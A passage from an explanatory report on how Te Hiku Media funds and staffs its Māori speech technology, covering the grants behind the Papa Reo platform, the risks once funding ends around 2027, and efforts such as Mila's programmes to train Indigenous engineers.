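Still, some useful tests would be simple to run. A station could ask each transcriber to type half of a set of interviews by ear and correct the software's draft for the other half, in random order, and record how long each method took. A language class could let half its students use a pronunciation app this term and the other half next term. Between terms, a teacher who didn't know which students had used the app would mark everyone. Neither test would require anyone to give up control of the data.

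### What pays for Papa Reo

Te Hiku funded its technology with a series of fixed-term public grants. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* lists the grants that came before that award, and Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation* covers the pronunciation app.

| Period | Source of money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Vision Mātauranga Capability Fund | A placement for Keoni Mahelona, to build the station's skills in science |
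| 2017–18 | Ka Hao, a Māori digital technology fund | The first Māori speech recogniser |
| By 2019, and again for the Rongo app | Te Mātāwai, a Māori language body | A pronunciation prototype, then the app |
| 2020 to about 2027 | Strategic Science Investment Fund | Papa Reo, the language platform (NZ$13 million) |

Papa Reo was the only project based outside a university to win money from the government's data science platform funding. Its award was NZ$13 million over seven years, or about NZ$1.86 million a year. Leoni and colleagues counted 11 people on the station's data science project in 2024. If the award had to cover all of them, it would provide about NZ$169,000 a year per person for salaries, computers, outside partners and everything else. Even if New Zealand dollars were worth as much as American ones, the full NZ$13 million would buy at most 520 of the 16,000 chips that Meta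 used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

The grant ends in about 2027, and the announcements of the award do not include a plan for funding the platform afterwards. A finished model can still be used after a grant ends, and Te Hiku's speech recogniser should be fairly cheap to run because it is much smaller than the largest Whisper models. But someone has to pay for the servers, keep them secure, answer requests for access and correct the model as the language changes.

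The station keeps control of its model by not giving out copies, which makes this problem worse. If Te Hiku's service closed, software that relies on it would stop transcribing, whereas anyone with a copy of Omnilingual ASR could go on using it even if Meta lost interest. A community could reduce the risk by placing a sealed copy of its model with another iwi organisation, which would have permission to run it only if the original organisation failed.

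Te Hiku could charge for its service instead of relying on grants, but its own decisions limit this option. It has refused commercial offers for its data, and its agreement with RNZ bars it from making money from access to the recordings. Charging for a model trained partly on those recordings might breach that condition, or at least offend the families who agreed to it.

Funding for Māori broadcasting affects the technology too, because radio supplies the recordings and employs people who know the language. In May, Te Māngai Pāho (2026), the agency that funds Māori broadcasting, welcomed $48 million in new money for the sector over four years. But the agency also loses $16 million of temporary funding in 2026/27, from a total of about $66 million. If the new money arrives in equal instalments and all goes through the agency, it will replace $12 million of that loss. The agency expected to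 have less to spend than the year before and was still waiting to learn how the government would allocate the new money.

Smaller projects are more vulnerable to setbacks. If talks about guardianship of the Waikato-Maniapoto voice take too long, the three iwi could agree to look after it just as its year of donated hosting ends.

### Who will maintain the models

Money alone would not be enough, because few people have both engineering skills and knowledge of the language. Te Hiku built up this expertise gradually. During the Kōrero Māori campaign, it hired Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington company, to help develop its speech tools. The Papa Reo plan added academics from Cambridge and Oxford and the machine learning group at Mozilla, and offered supervision for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. By 2024, nine of the 11 people on the station's data science project were Indigenous,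 according to Leoni and colleagues. Few other communities could do the same without a grant of similar size.

Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, runs two programmes that spread the skills more widely. Its First Languages AI Reality initiative, which Michael Running Wolf co-founded, is working on speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America. Its Indigenous Pathfinders in AI programme gives Indigenous participants seven weeks of intensive training in machine learning. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes three projects that participants presented in July 2026: a tool that tracks the cumulative effects of land developments, a dental care app that stores health data locally, and a teaching platform called Portage. The participants designed all three to run inside the community, with no data leaving the network.

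In seven weeks, participants can build a prototype and learn what to ask a contractor, but they probably can't learn to diagnose why a speech recogniser has stopped spelling a dialect correctly, as Te Hiku's team had to. Investors spoke at the same event, so some prototypes may find funding, but it is too early to know whether any will be used regularly.

Training people does not guarantee that they stay, either. Banks, hospitals and technology companies also need the skills that keep a speech model running, and most of them can pay more than a tribal radio station. Kingsley Eng, who built the Waikato-Maniapoto voice, now works as a machine learning engineer for a toolmaker. He may still be willing to help, but the iwi that take over the voice will need somebody whose job is to repair it.
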